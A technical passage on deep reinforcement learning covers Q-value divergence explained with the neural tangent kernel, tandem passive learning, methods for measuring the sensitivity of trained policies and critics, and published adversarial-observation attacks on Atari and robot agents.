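Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) used the kernel to follow all the errors in a dataset at once, in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*. Let X be the list of recorded pairs. For each record, the target contains the value of another pair, made up of the next state and the action that the critic rates highest there. Let X* be the list of these pairs, and let u be the list of errors, Q(X) − r − γQ(X*). The matrix G(X, X) holds the kernel between every two recorded pairs, and G(X*, X) holds the kernel between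 the pairs in the targets and the recorded ones. A gradient step on the whole dataset changes the predictions Q(X) by −ηG(X, X)u and the values Q(X*) by −ηG(X*, X)u. The new errors are therefore

u′ = u − ηG(X, X)u + γηG(X*, X)u = (I + ηA)u

with A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X). The term with G(X, X) moves the predictions towards their targets, while the term with G(X*, X) moves the targets themselves.

With a single record, the matrices are ordinary numbers. Take G(x, x) = 1, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, and suppose the prediction is 1 below its target. If G(x*, x) = 1.2, one step raises the prediction by 0.1 and the value of the unseen pair by 0.12, which raises the target by 0.1188. The gap grows to 1.0188. After 100 such steps it is 1.0188¹⁰⁰, or about 6.4 times its original size. If G(x*, x) = 0.5 instead, each step multiplies the gap by 0.9495, and less than 1% of it remains after 100 steps. The gap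 grows whenever G(x*, x) exceeds 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Yue and colleagues call this growth self-excitation, because updating the critic toward its target pushes the target further away.

k(x*, x) can exceed k(x, x) only if the unseen pair has a longer gradient than the recorded one, because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. In the single-weight critic, larger torques have longer gradients. Gradients also tend to lengthen with larger inputs in ReLU networks, which become linear far from the origin. Yue and colleagues computed the kernel for a two-layer network with two inputs and found that a small change in the output at (0.1, 0.2) came with a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4).

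With many records, the eigenvalues of A replace the single number. An eigenvector is a pattern of errors that each step multiplies by 1 + ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. For a small learning rate η, the pattern grows if the real part of λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The errors therefore diverge if any eigenvalue has a positive real part.

The equation is the same for errors in either direction, but the maximum makes their effects different. If the prediction starts above its target, the update lowers it and lowers the value of the unseen action even more. Another action soon has the highest value, and the target stops falling. When the values are rising, the unseen action's value rises more than those of the other actions and remains the maximum, so the target keeps rising. This is probably why divergence usually appears as overestimation.

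### Checking the predictions

Yue and colleagues tested the eigenvalue criterion on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. They varied γ, which multiplies the part of A that moves the targets. Higher γ gave larger eigenvalues, and the runs with a positive eigenvalue were the ones in which the predictions later passed a million. Within a run, the predictions stayed stable until the largest eigenvalue rose well above zero.

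The theory also predicts how fast the values grow. If the biases of a two-layer ReLU network are negligible, multiplying every weight by p multiplies both its output and its kernel by about p². The kernel therefore grows in proportion to the values, so the values grow faster than exponentially and reach infinity after a finite number of steps. Until then, 1/Q falls linearly. Yue and colleagues trained such a network by plain gradient descent and fitted a line to 1/Q over steps 450 to 500. The line reached zero at step 605, the same step at which the network's output and weights stopped being valid numbers.

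Under Adam, each weight changes by roughly the same amount at every step, however large the gradient becomes. The weights therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps, and the output of an L-layer network grows as the L-th power of that number. Yue and colleagues trained three-layer critics on D4RL and found cubic growth, so the values rose eightfold each time the number of steps doubled.

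During divergence, the chosen actions moved to the edge of the permitted range. For the walker, that would mean running the motors at full torque regardless of its posture. The kernel between an action and the recorded data tends to be largest at the edge, so each update raises the values of edge actions the most, and they remain the actions with the highest estimated values.

The collapse at step 605 and the cubic growth confirm the theory's account of divergence once it is under way, but they provide less evidence about why it begins. The comparison across values of γ is better evidence for that, as is the finding that layer normalisation, which changes the kernel, kept both the eigenvalue and the Q-values low.

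The derivation assumes that the learning rate is very small and that the highest-valued actions stop changing. The growth laws also require the kernel to settle into a fixed pattern, apart from its overall size. Yue and colleagues observed both kinds of stability in their experiments but could not fully explain why training reaches them. Their analysis does not cover online learning, where new data keep disturbing the kernel.

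They also left out the target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic that most algorithms use to compute targets. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) included one and derived an exact solution for infinitely wide networks in a deterministic environment, with targets that stay frozen for a period and batches of data that change. Its version learned stably on a small grid world.

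Freezing the targets does not remove self-excitation in the one-record example. Suppose the critic fits its frozen target completely, closing a gap of 1. The unseen pair's value rises by 1.2, so at the next refresh the target is 1.188 above the prediction. The gap grows by 19% per refresh instead of 1.9% per step. If thousands of steps separate the refreshes, divergence is much slower, but the boundary is still at 1.01. With many records, a target network can also change which cases diverge. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) has to assume stable training for its theory, and describes the design of networks that guarantee it as an active area of research.

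### A passive learner with an active learner's data

A poor result in offline learning might mean that the dataset lacks the information needed for the task. To rule this out, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney's *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave one agent the exact data from which another had learned successfully. They called this tandem learning, after the bicycle, because both agents learn from the same data but only one chooses the actions. Fujimoto and colleagues had earlier tried a similar experiment on Hopper.

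An active agent played an Atari game for 200 million steps and learned with Double DQN. A passive agent had the same architecture and learning algorithm, and received the same batches in the same order. It differed only in its random initial weights and in never choosing the actions that produced the data. It did far worse on most games. After 100 million steps, the two agents gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 games. Their values were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took but differed more for the others.

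In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew as training continued. To test whether bootstrapping was the cause, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the active agent's targets. The overestimation almost disappeared, but the performance gap between the two narrowed only slightly, so inflated values accounted for only a small part of the gap in these games.

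In another version, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained active agent. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data it generated. Although the copy started with a near-optimal policy and trained on data from that same policy, its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

A further experiment removed bootstrapping and the maximum by training the copy to predict the active agent's actual returns, which is ordinary supervised learning. The prediction error on the data fell as expected, but the performance of the policy that chose the highest-valued action still collapsed.

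The likely reason is that the data contain few examples of the actions the active agent did not prefer. If that agent chooses at random among 18 actions in 1% of steps, each non-preferred action makes up only about one in 1,800 records at a given state. The loss hardly constrains such an action's value, and a slight overestimate is enough to make the passive agent choose it. That choice leads to states the active agent rarely visited, where the critic is even less reliable.

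Experiments that varied the data support this explanation. The passive agent came closer to the active one's performance when the active agent explored more. Having the game randomly repeat the previous action made no substantial difference, presumably because the agent still saw no new choices. Enlarging the passive agent's buffer from one million to four million records mostly delayed the decline. When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank considerably, and at 50% it vanished.

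The gap between the agents also depends on the network. On a simple balancing task, it was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer with the active agent and trained only that layer, it performed as well as the active agent. More updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so the gap was not caused by too little training. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) later found that the passive network's internal features also vary in fewer independent directions, though this could be a symptom rather than a cause.

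The tandem results limit what self-excitation can explain. It accounts for values that grow without bound, but a critic with reasonable values on its data can still rank other actions wrongly, and the policy depends only on the ranking. Atari games also have a small set of discrete actions, so the policy can't drift towards the edge of a continuous range. The relative importance of self-excitation and wrong rankings may therefore be different for a robot like the walker.

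*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains its policy inside a learned world model. Across 31 tasks, many in simulated robotics, agents that learned from another agent's data generally did worse than the agent that collected it. An offline agent recovered the lost performance after adding new experience equal to about 6% of its dataset. It collected this experience when the world model's errors suggested that it was in unfamiliar states.

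### Why new experience helps, and when it comes too late

Fujimoto and colleagues point out that extrapolation error can even be useful when an agent can test the actions it overestimates, because the error leads the agent to explore actions it has little data on.

To see how the correction works in the one-record example, suppose the agent tries the unseen action, the episode ends, and the critic also trains on the observed reward. Let k(x*, x*) be 2, which satisfies the requirement that it be at least 1.44 when k(x, x) is 1 and k(x*, x) is 1.2. With two records, A has the rows (0.188, 0.78) and (−1.2, −2). Its eigenvalues are about −0.40 and −1.42, so both patterns of error now shrink. The slower one falls to about 2% of its initial size in 100 steps.

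However, the correction works only if the critic trains on the new record often enough. If the algorithm samples the new record less than 9.4% as often as the old one, the eigenvalues have positive real parts and the errors grow again. A large buffer of older experience can therefore weaken the effect of new data.

With bootstrapping, the most frequent updates can also go to states whose targets are still wrong. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) gives the example of a tree of seven states, in which each episode starts at the root and ends with a reward at one of four leaves, so each leaf is visited less often than the root. The targets higher up depend on the values at the leaves, so the frequent updates at the root mostly copy errors that the agent has not yet corrected. The network also generalises between similar states, so a wrong update at one can spoil a correct value at another.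 In experiments on small problems with known true values, Kumar and colleagues found long periods in which errors tended to increase at the states that the policy visited most.

They also proved that, in some problems with 2ᴴ states, the number of updates needed grows at least in proportion to γ⁻ᴴ, even when the critic can represent the right values almost perfectly and every transition is available. This bound grows slowly with H when γ is close to 1. For γ = 0.99, γ⁻ᴴ is only 2.7 at H = 100, but about 23,000 at H = 1,000.

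New observations also have to correct errors as fast as training increases them. Many recent algorithms make several updates for each new step of experience to learn more from limited data. In the one-record example, one update increases the error by 1.9%, while 32 updates increase it by about 81% before the next observation arrives.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They collected 1,000 random steps on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, made between 25,000 and 100,000 updates on them, and then continued training normally. The value estimates rose far beyond any possible return, even at state-action pairs in the data, although the algorithm used the lower of two critics' estimates to limit overestimation. The agents could often still learn afterwards, but those that had made more updates on the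 initial data took longer to start improving.

To test whether unseen actions had caused the divergence, Hussing and colleagues added a penalty that kept the policy's actions close to those in the buffer during the initial updates. The values rose much less, though they still diverged somewhat. The researchers suspect that the Adam optimizer contributes to the remaining growth, because its running averages of past gradients can carry a bad update forward. They also saw divergence in ordinary training on a simulated humanoid with 32 updates per step, where it could begin at any time, not only early on, when data were scarce.

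Even a critic that does not diverge may recover slowly from overestimation. Voelcker and colleagues trained an agent to control a simulated dog, collecting new data throughout and using a network designed to prevent runaway values. The values stayed finite, but severe overestimation from early training took a long time to fade.

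## Measuring the sensitivity of a trained policy or critic

Inflated values and steep untrained slopes may not show up in the training loss, so detecting them requires testing the agent's networks directly. The test has five steps: choosing the inputs, estimating which directions are tangent to the data, splitting the network's gradient into tangent and normal components, searching for the worst perturbation of each type, and measuring how much each one reduces the agent's return.

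### Choosing the input and the reference data

For a policy, we test sensitivity to the observation. For a critic, we can test sensitivity to the whole state-action pair or, with the state held fixed, to the action alone. The second test is closer to how the policy update exploits the critic, because the update changes only the action. *RetraQ* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) takes this view and treats the actions recorded at each state as a separate surface. In a continuous task the same state rarely recurs, so the tester has to take actions from similar states or from a generative model of the data.

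The reference data should be what the network learned from, either the offline dataset or the replay buffer at the end of training. The test points should come from separate episodes of the current policy.

Dividing each reading by its standard deviation in the reference data usually gives a common scale, but it fails for a contact sensor that always read zero, because the standard deviation is also zero. It is better to scale such a reading by a plausible sensor error than to drop it, because training never changed its weights.

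### Estimating the tangent space

The standard method is principal component analysis on a small neighbourhood. Take the k reference points nearest to the test point, compute the covariance matrix of their coordinates, and keep the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, qₘ are the directions in which the neighbours spread out most. The matrix

P = q₁q₁ᵀ + … + qₘqₘᵀ

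projects any vector v onto the estimated tangent space, and v − Pv is the normal part.

The number m should match the intrinsic dimension of the data. The estimated dimension for the simulated cheetah, which has as many torques and readings as the walker, was 6.58, about half the upper bound of Tiwari and colleagues. Seven is therefore a reasonable first choice for the walker.

Choosing k is harder. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) gives a rough rate for the error with n reference points:

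√((m + log(1/δ)) / k) + (1/τ)(k/n)^(1/m)

Here δ is the accepted probability of a larger error, and τ is larger for manifolds that curve more gently. Using more neighbours reduces the first term, which comes from the finite sample, but widens the neighbourhood and so increases the second, which comes from curvature. With m = 7 and a million records, a hundred neighbours extend over about a quarter of the data's range, ignoring constants. Halving that width with the same k would take 128 times as many records.

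The alternative is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses each input to m numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the input from them. The decoder's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the reconstructed readings with respect to the m numbers, so its columns span the tangent space of the decoder's output surface. A singular value decomposition converts these columns into perpendicular unit vectors, from which P is calculated as before.

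Anders and colleagues used nearest neighbours for small greyscale images of digits and clothing, where the method worked. The colour photographs in CIFAR-10 were too sparse for a photograph's neighbours to be small variations of it, so they trained an autoencoder instead, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. An autoencoder learns from the whole dataset, so it works better with sparse samples, but it gives the tangent space of the surface it learned, which may be wrong wherever it reconstructs the data badly. A smooth decoder will also round off the corners in the data where the walker's foot strikes the ground.

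Mackey and colleagues found that, in their small network, derivatives gave a more accurate estimate of the geometry than neighbouring points did. They used the network's Jacobian to carry tangent directions forward from the input, and recovered the true geometry almost perfectly. However, they already had good tangent directions at the input, whereas an autoencoder has to learn them.

For the walker's 17 readings, neighbours are a sensible starting point, with an autoencoder as a check. For camera images, the autoencoder is more realistic. If P₁ and P₂ are the two projections, the trace of P₁P₂ divided by m measures their agreement. It is 1 for identical tangent spaces and averages m/d for unrelated ones, or 0.41 for seven directions among 17 readings.

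Flow policies provide a third estimate of P. A flow policy generates an action by gradually transforming random noise, and it can also map a slightly noisy action to an estimate of the clean one. This map removes displacements away from the data but largely keeps displacements along them, so its Jacobian approximates P. Liu and colleagues tested this on flat manifolds they constructed. In up to 32 dimensions, the Jacobian removed more than 90% of the normal component at every setting of the map's guidance level except the highest. In 512 dimensions, with the same training budget, it removed at most 16%.

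### Splitting the gradient

Consider a robot with one joint, whose state s is its speed and whose action a is a torque, both suitably scaled. The policy that collected the data always applied a = 0.75s, so the recorded pairs lie on a line in the plane. The unit tangent along this line is t = (0.8, 0.6), and the unit normal is n = (−0.6, 0.8). Suppose the true return and the trained critic are

true return = 10 + 0.8s + 0.6a

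Q(s, a) = 10 − s + 3a

Both equal 10 + 1.25s on the line, so the critic fits its data perfectly. Its gradient is g = (−1, 3). The tangent slope is t·g = −0.8 + 1.8 = 1, and the normal slope is n·g = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. The gradient splits into a tangent part (0.8, 0.6) and a normal part (−1.8, 2.4), which is three times as long.

Now take the recorded pair (0.8, 0.6) and move it by 0.1 in different directions:

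| Change | New pair | Critic | True return | Critic's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.80, 0.60) | 11.00 | 11.00 | 0 |
| Along the line | (0.88, 0.66) | 11.10 | 11.10 | 0 |
| Perpendicular to the line | (0.74, 0.68) | 11.30 | 11.00 | 0.30 |
| Torque only | (0.80, 0.70) | 11.30 | 11.06 | 0.24 |

A policy can change only the torque, and the torque direction is partly tangent and partly normal to the manifold. If the policy follows the critic up to the maximum torque of 1, the critic predicts a return of 12.20, but the true return is 11.24.

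The normal-to-tangent ratio should be compared with a baseline, because even a gradient unrelated to the data has both normal and tangent parts. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the tangent share ‖Pg‖/‖g‖ for image classifiers. A random vector has a share of about √(m/d). The classifiers' gradients exceeded this baseline on all six datasets, although one baseline was only about 0.1. For the walker, a random gradient would have a tangent share of about 0.64 and a normal-to-tangent ratio of about 1.2. A report should give the lengths of both parts, because the ratio can also be high when the tangent part is tiny.

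A large normal slope in a critic may be correct, but the data barely constrain it, even when noise spreads the samples around the manifold. Liu and colleagues show that if all the data lie within a distance δ of the manifold, two critics that differ by at most ε on the data can have normal slopes that differ by ε/δ. With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.5, the slopes can differ by 25 units of value per unit of distance.

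The walker's policy has six outputs, so its gradient is a 6 × 17 Jacobian J. The largest singular values of JP and J(I − P) are the policy's steepest tangent and normal slopes. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu et al., 2026) adds a matrix M that weights the action components, so errors in an important joint can count for more. A small displacement Δ of the observation then changes the action by about √(ΔᵀJᵀMJΔ).

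Because the policy has six outputs, at least 11 of the 17 input directions have no first-order effect at any given state, but these directions may differ between states. Christie and colleagues therefore average JᵀMJ over nearby states. If an eigenvalue of the average is close to zero, its eigenvector is a direction that has almost no first-order effect on the policy's output at any of those states.

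If no tangent estimate is trustworthy, comparing networks trained from different initial weights can help. Melamed and Caruana trained several text classifiers this way on the same data, and looked for words whose gradients were moderate in size and similar across the networks. In a negative film review, this picked out phrases such as "poor story", while the largest gradients belonged to neutral words. The same comparison should work for critics trained offline on one dataset. Agents that collect their own data would also differ because their training data differ.

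### Searching within each part

The gradient describes the effect of only very small perturbations, so a further test perturbs the input by a realistic amount ε, such as the error expected from a worn sensor. The search for the worst normal perturbation starts from a random vector of length ε that is normal to the manifold. It repeatedly moves this vector in the direction that increases the change in output, removes its tangent part and rescales it to length ε. The random start is necessary because the squared change in output has zero gradient at the unperturbed input. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) also describes searches for the smallest perturbation that has a chosen effect, which suit agents with a short list of actions.

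On a curved manifold, a tangent step leaves the manifold, so the tangent search needs to move the perturbed point back onto it. On the joint-angle circle, the function g had zero tangent sensitivity at (1, 0), but a tangent step to (1, 0.1) raises g from 1 to 1.5 because the new point lies 0.005 outside the circle. Moving the point back to the circle gives g = 0.995. With real data, the autoencoder can make this correction by reconstructing the perturbed input.

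Random perturbations of the same length serve as a control. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, applied random tangent and normal perturbations to CIFAR-10 classifiers. Ordinary networks responded more strongly to the normal perturbations. As the researchers trained for more robustness, the normal response fell first while the tangent response stayed roughly constant. With still more robust training, the tangent response also fell and accuracy dropped steeply. Both changes would have looked like improvements if the researchers had used a single sensitivity score.

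The control also provides a rough check on the search. If the output is nearly linear and the normal space has q dimensions, the worst perturbation should change a single output about √q times as much as a typical random one, or about 3.2 times as much when q = 10. A search that finds nothing worse than a typical random perturbation has probably failed.

### From output to return

One can measure the effect on a policy by running whole episodes in which the policy receives perturbed observations while the simulator continues from the true state. One can then compare their average return with that of unperturbed and randomly perturbed episodes that use the same starting states and random seeds.

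*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes the maximal action difference attack, which perturbs the observation at each step to change the policy's action as much as possible. However, the largest change is not always the most harmful. The critic can help pick harmful perturbations if it evaluates the perturbed action at the true state. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses Q(s, π(s + δ)), where s is the true state and δ is the perturbation, because the critic may be unreliable at s + δ.

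Both searches work one step at a time. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) criticises gradient attacks for missing effects that build up over an episode. One remedy is to train a second agent whose actions are the perturbations, as in the ATLA method that *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes. A policy that withstands both single-step searches may still fail against a trained adversary.

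To check a critic, one can set the simulator to a chosen state, apply the chosen action, follow the policy and add up the discounted rewards. The average over repeated runs is an unbiased estimate of the true value. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) averaged returns over 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer, and found clear overestimation. Runs that stop too early can make an accurate critic appear to overestimate. For example, if a walker keeps earning 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the true value is 100, but a run stopped after 100 steps gives a return of only about 63.

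*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) tracked 1,000 recorded state-action pairs, with three runs from each, and compared the training critic with control critics trained from scratch on separate data. The control critics' squared error tended to grow as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour, but they did not share the training critic's upward bias. Such a difference suggests that the policy has exploited errors specific to its own critic.

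A test of the critic should include perturbed actions and the actions the current policy prefers, as well as recorded state-action pairs. In a 16-dimensional problem that Liu and colleagues constructed, following the critic's full gradient led to actions with a predicted score of 1.50 and a true score of −16.8. For an impossible observation, the test compares the critic's output with its output at the nearest real observation.

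### Korkmaz's steepest directions

Testing one input at a time does not reveal whether an agent has the same weakness throughout an episode. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for this, aimed at agents that choose the highest-valued action from a short list. Let a* be the agent's choice at state s. For a perturbation of length ε in direction w, the perturbed state is ŝ = s + εw, and the steepest direction is the unit vector w that maximises

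maxₐ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)

This is how far the value of the original action falls below that of the best action after the perturbation. Korkmaz approximates the search with a single gradient. A softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities, and the loss J is the negative logarithm of the probability of a*. The gradient of J with respect to the observation points in the direction that lowers this probability fastest.

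The algorithm runs the agent, computes this gradient gᵢ at each of n states, and averages the products:

L = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

For any unit vector z, zᵀLz is the average squared slope along z. The eigenvector G with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction to which the agent is most sensitive over the run. Opposite gradients reinforce each other in L but would cancel in a plain average. G has as many entries as the observation, so it can be displayed as an image. In Pong, it highlighted the area where the agent's paddle moves.

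To compare two runs, Korkmaz takes the steepest direction from the second, measures the average squared slope along it in the first run's states, and divides by the slope along the first run's own steepest direction. The result lies between 0 and 1. These are some of the figures for Double DQN agents on four Atari games, with the first run always unaltered:

| Second run | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
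|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| JPEG compression | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Blurring | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard search for small adversarial perturbations, changed the steepest direction greatly in three games but hardly at all in Freeway. Blurring changed it in all four. The first row is the baseline for the others. Two unaltered runs of Pong scored only 0.49 there, so a single run does not reliably show that agent's weakness.

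Korkmaz also tested agents trained to resist adversarial perturbations. These agents still had steep directions, but they were concentrated in small, separate patches of the screen. In RoadRunner and Freeway, their sensitivity varied more from state to state than that of ordinary agents. Because the plots show standardised gradients, they are evidence that sensitivity was more uneven, but not necessarily that it was greater overall.

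The softmax gives some states far more weight than others. With two actions and a temperature of 1, the gradient of J is the probability of the action not chosen times the difference between the two actions' gradients. That probability is about 0.48 if the values differ by 0.1, and 0.00005 if they differ by 10. L squares the gradients, so states where the actions are almost tied dominate it, and at many of these states the two actions may be equally good. The method also doesn't separate tangent from normal directions, but projecting each gᵢ with P before averaging would separate them. For continuous actions, the average of JᵀMJ plays the same role as L, with J again the policy's Jacobian.

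### How measurements go wrong

A neighbourhood that is too wide tilts the estimated tangent space, so part of the normal slope is counted as tangent slope. Suppose the joint-angle data cover 0° to 90° and the test point is at 0°, so all its neighbours lie on one side. If they extend to 30°, the estimated tangent is off by 15°, and the function g appears to have a tangent slope of 26 instead of 0. With neighbours up to 5°, the false slope is 4.4. A tangent slope that keeps shrinking as the neighbourhood narrows is a sign of this problem. *Tangent space estimation for smooth embeddings of Riemannian manifolds* (2012) concludes that the width should be inversely proportional to the curvature, so a single k may not suit the whole dataset. In seven dimensions, halving the width leaves only about one neighbour in 128, so an autoencoder may be the only option.

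In small neighbourhoods, sensor noise can spread the points as much as the manifold does. *Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) compared 5 and 100 neighbours on points from a noisy torus and found that no fixed number worked well everywhere. If noise directions are included among the m tangent directions, the estimated normal slope is too small. One can detect this by doubling the neighbourhood's width and comparing the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue due to a tangent direction grows about fourfold and one due to curvature about sixteenfold, while one due to noise barely changes. Only directions whose eigenvalues grow about fourfold belong in P.

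Units can change the result as much as the network does. If the one-joint robot reported its speed in units a tenth as large, every speed reading would be ten times as large. The critic's gradient would become (−0.1, 3) and the ratio of normal to tangent slope would rise from 3 to 24, although its predictions would not change. A ratio that changes this much under another reasonable scaling is weak evidence about the network. The remedy is to fix the scale in advance, preferably so that one unit is an equally plausible error for every sensor, and to compare networks only on that scale.

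Small gradients can make a sensitive network look insensitive. Suppose a policy's final tanh receives 5 and returns a torque of 0.9999. The slope of tanh there is about 0.00018, so the gradient almost vanishes, but a perturbation that changes the 5 to −5 reverses the torque. Measuring the gradient before the tanh avoids this problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes other causes of misleading gradients, including operations without a usable derivative and randomness inside the network.

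A gradient search may be underestimating sensitivity if it does worse than a search without gradients, or if it does not improve with more iterations. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists both tests among the properties of sound gradients. Passing such tests does not prove that the gradients are sound, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to the standard list of five. A low measured sensitivity is therefore more credible if several different searches, with several random starts and step sizes, all fail to find a large change.

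Finally, a large change of action may not reduce the return. While the ball in Pong is moving away, the agent can move its paddle the wrong way and still get back in time. In such cases, the actions differ greatly with and without the perturbation, but the returns differ no more than they normally vary between episodes. If returns have a standard deviation of 500, the difference between two averages of ten independent episodes has a standard error of about 220. Running more episodes and pairing the random seeds reduce this error. Perturbing the observation only at selected moments, such as when a walking robot's foot lands, also helps show when a wrong action makes the robot fall.

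## How policies fail on unfamiliar observations and states

A trained policy can receive an unfamiliar input because something altered the observation, or because the environment is in a state that the policy never visited in training. An altered observation does not change the true state, so the best action stays the same, but a new state may require an action that the policy never learned. Researchers have tested both cases on policies with fixed weights.

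### Altered screens

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents on four Atari games with three algorithms: DQN, and two that learn a policy directly, TRPO and A3C. Each agent received the last four screens in greyscale, 84 × 84 pixels each, with brightness scaled to lie between 0 and 1. That makes 28,224 numbers. The attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every one of them up or down by the same small amount ε:

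η = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the observation and J is the same loss that Korkmaz uses to search for steepest directions, so the perturbation η makes the agent's preferred action less likely.

In many cases ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so rounding to those steps erases a change this small. The attacker therefore has to change the numbers that enter the network directly. As with the robot's 80 contact sensors, small changes with the right signs add up. If an output has a slope of magnitude 0.05 with respect to each of the 28,224 inputs, changing every input by 0.001 with the right sign moves that output by about 1.4, while random signs typically move it by less than 0.01.

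Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels. At ε = 0.001, that is enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white. This did the most damage of the three kinds of perturbation they compared. In one example from Pong, the attack added a false ball below the real one. A policy that chases the false ball is reacting to something that matters in the game, unlike a policy that reacts to invisible noise.

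The attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* worked on all three algorithms, though DQN agents were the most vulnerable. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), which appeared at about the same time, reports that very small perturbations also fooled an A3C agent in Pong.

Perturbations computed on one agent also harmed agents trained on the same game from different initial weights and, to a lesser degree, agents trained with a different algorithm. Perturbations limited to a few pixels transferred best. Against agents trained with a different algorithm, they were nearly as harmful as when they were computed on the target network itself.

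### One direction for many states

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) tested whether a perturbation must be computed for the state it is applied to. She took one random state, searched for a small change that altered the agent's action there, and kept only the direction of that change. She then added a step in that direction to every observation in a different episode. The step had a fixed length, short enough that random noise of the same length did little harm.

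Korkmaz reports the damage as a percentage of the gap between the agent's normal score and the score it gets by always choosing the worst action. These are her results for Double DQN agents in six games, averaged over ten episodes. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner search, the "sparse" search favours changing few pixels.

| Perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
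|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| New direction in every state (sparse) | 65 | 82 | 10 | 75 | 82 | 100 |
| One direction, same game (sparse) | 76 | 96 | 61 | 98 | 52 | 100 |
| One direction, another game (sparse) | 50 | 82 | 91 | 99 | 31 | 95 |
| One direction, another game (Carlini–Wagner) | 2 | 92 | 30 | 4 | 2 | 97 |

A repeated error can be worse than a series of unrelated ones. In JamesBond, using the same direction in every state did far more harm than using a new one in each. The new directions pushed the agent towards a different wrong action each time, whereas the single direction kept pushing it towards the same one, and the agent could no longer jump far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action, and the agent got stuck.

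Korkmaz attributes the shared directions to fragile patterns in the games themselves, like those Ilyas and colleagues proposed for photographs. She argues that if a direction pushes the agent towards one action from many different states, the agent probably uses a pattern along that direction to choose the action. Directions from ordinary agents also harmed agents trained to resist perturbations, with losses of 40% to 100% in the same game.

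Steep directions shared between states are weak evidence for this explanation, because untrained weights would produce them too. In the two-layer network of Melamed and colleagues, the gradient perpendicular to the data is a sum over the active hidden units. Two states that each activate a random half of the units share about half of their active units, so their perpendicular gradients have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. A direction that is steep in one state is therefore likely to be steep in many others, regardless of the data.

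Sharing between games is harder to explain that way, since the agents started from different random weights. It does suggest a common cause, but the last two rows of the table don't show what it is. With the Carlini–Wagner search, directions from another game did no more harm than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. Directions found with the sparse search were harmful in all six games, just as the few-pixel perturbations of Huang and colleagues transferred best between algorithms. Perhaps a handful of strongly altered pixels looks like a small object to any network that has learned to follow small objects. Noise spread evenly over the screen can't test this, so a better control would be an equally sparse pattern at random positions.

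### An opponent that falls over

Another agent can create unfamiliar observations without tampering with the victim's sensors. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) studied pairs of simulated humanoid robots competing in simple games. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The robots had already trained against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning. The training algorithm had access to the runner's behaviour but not its weights.

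The new blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without any contact between them. The blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

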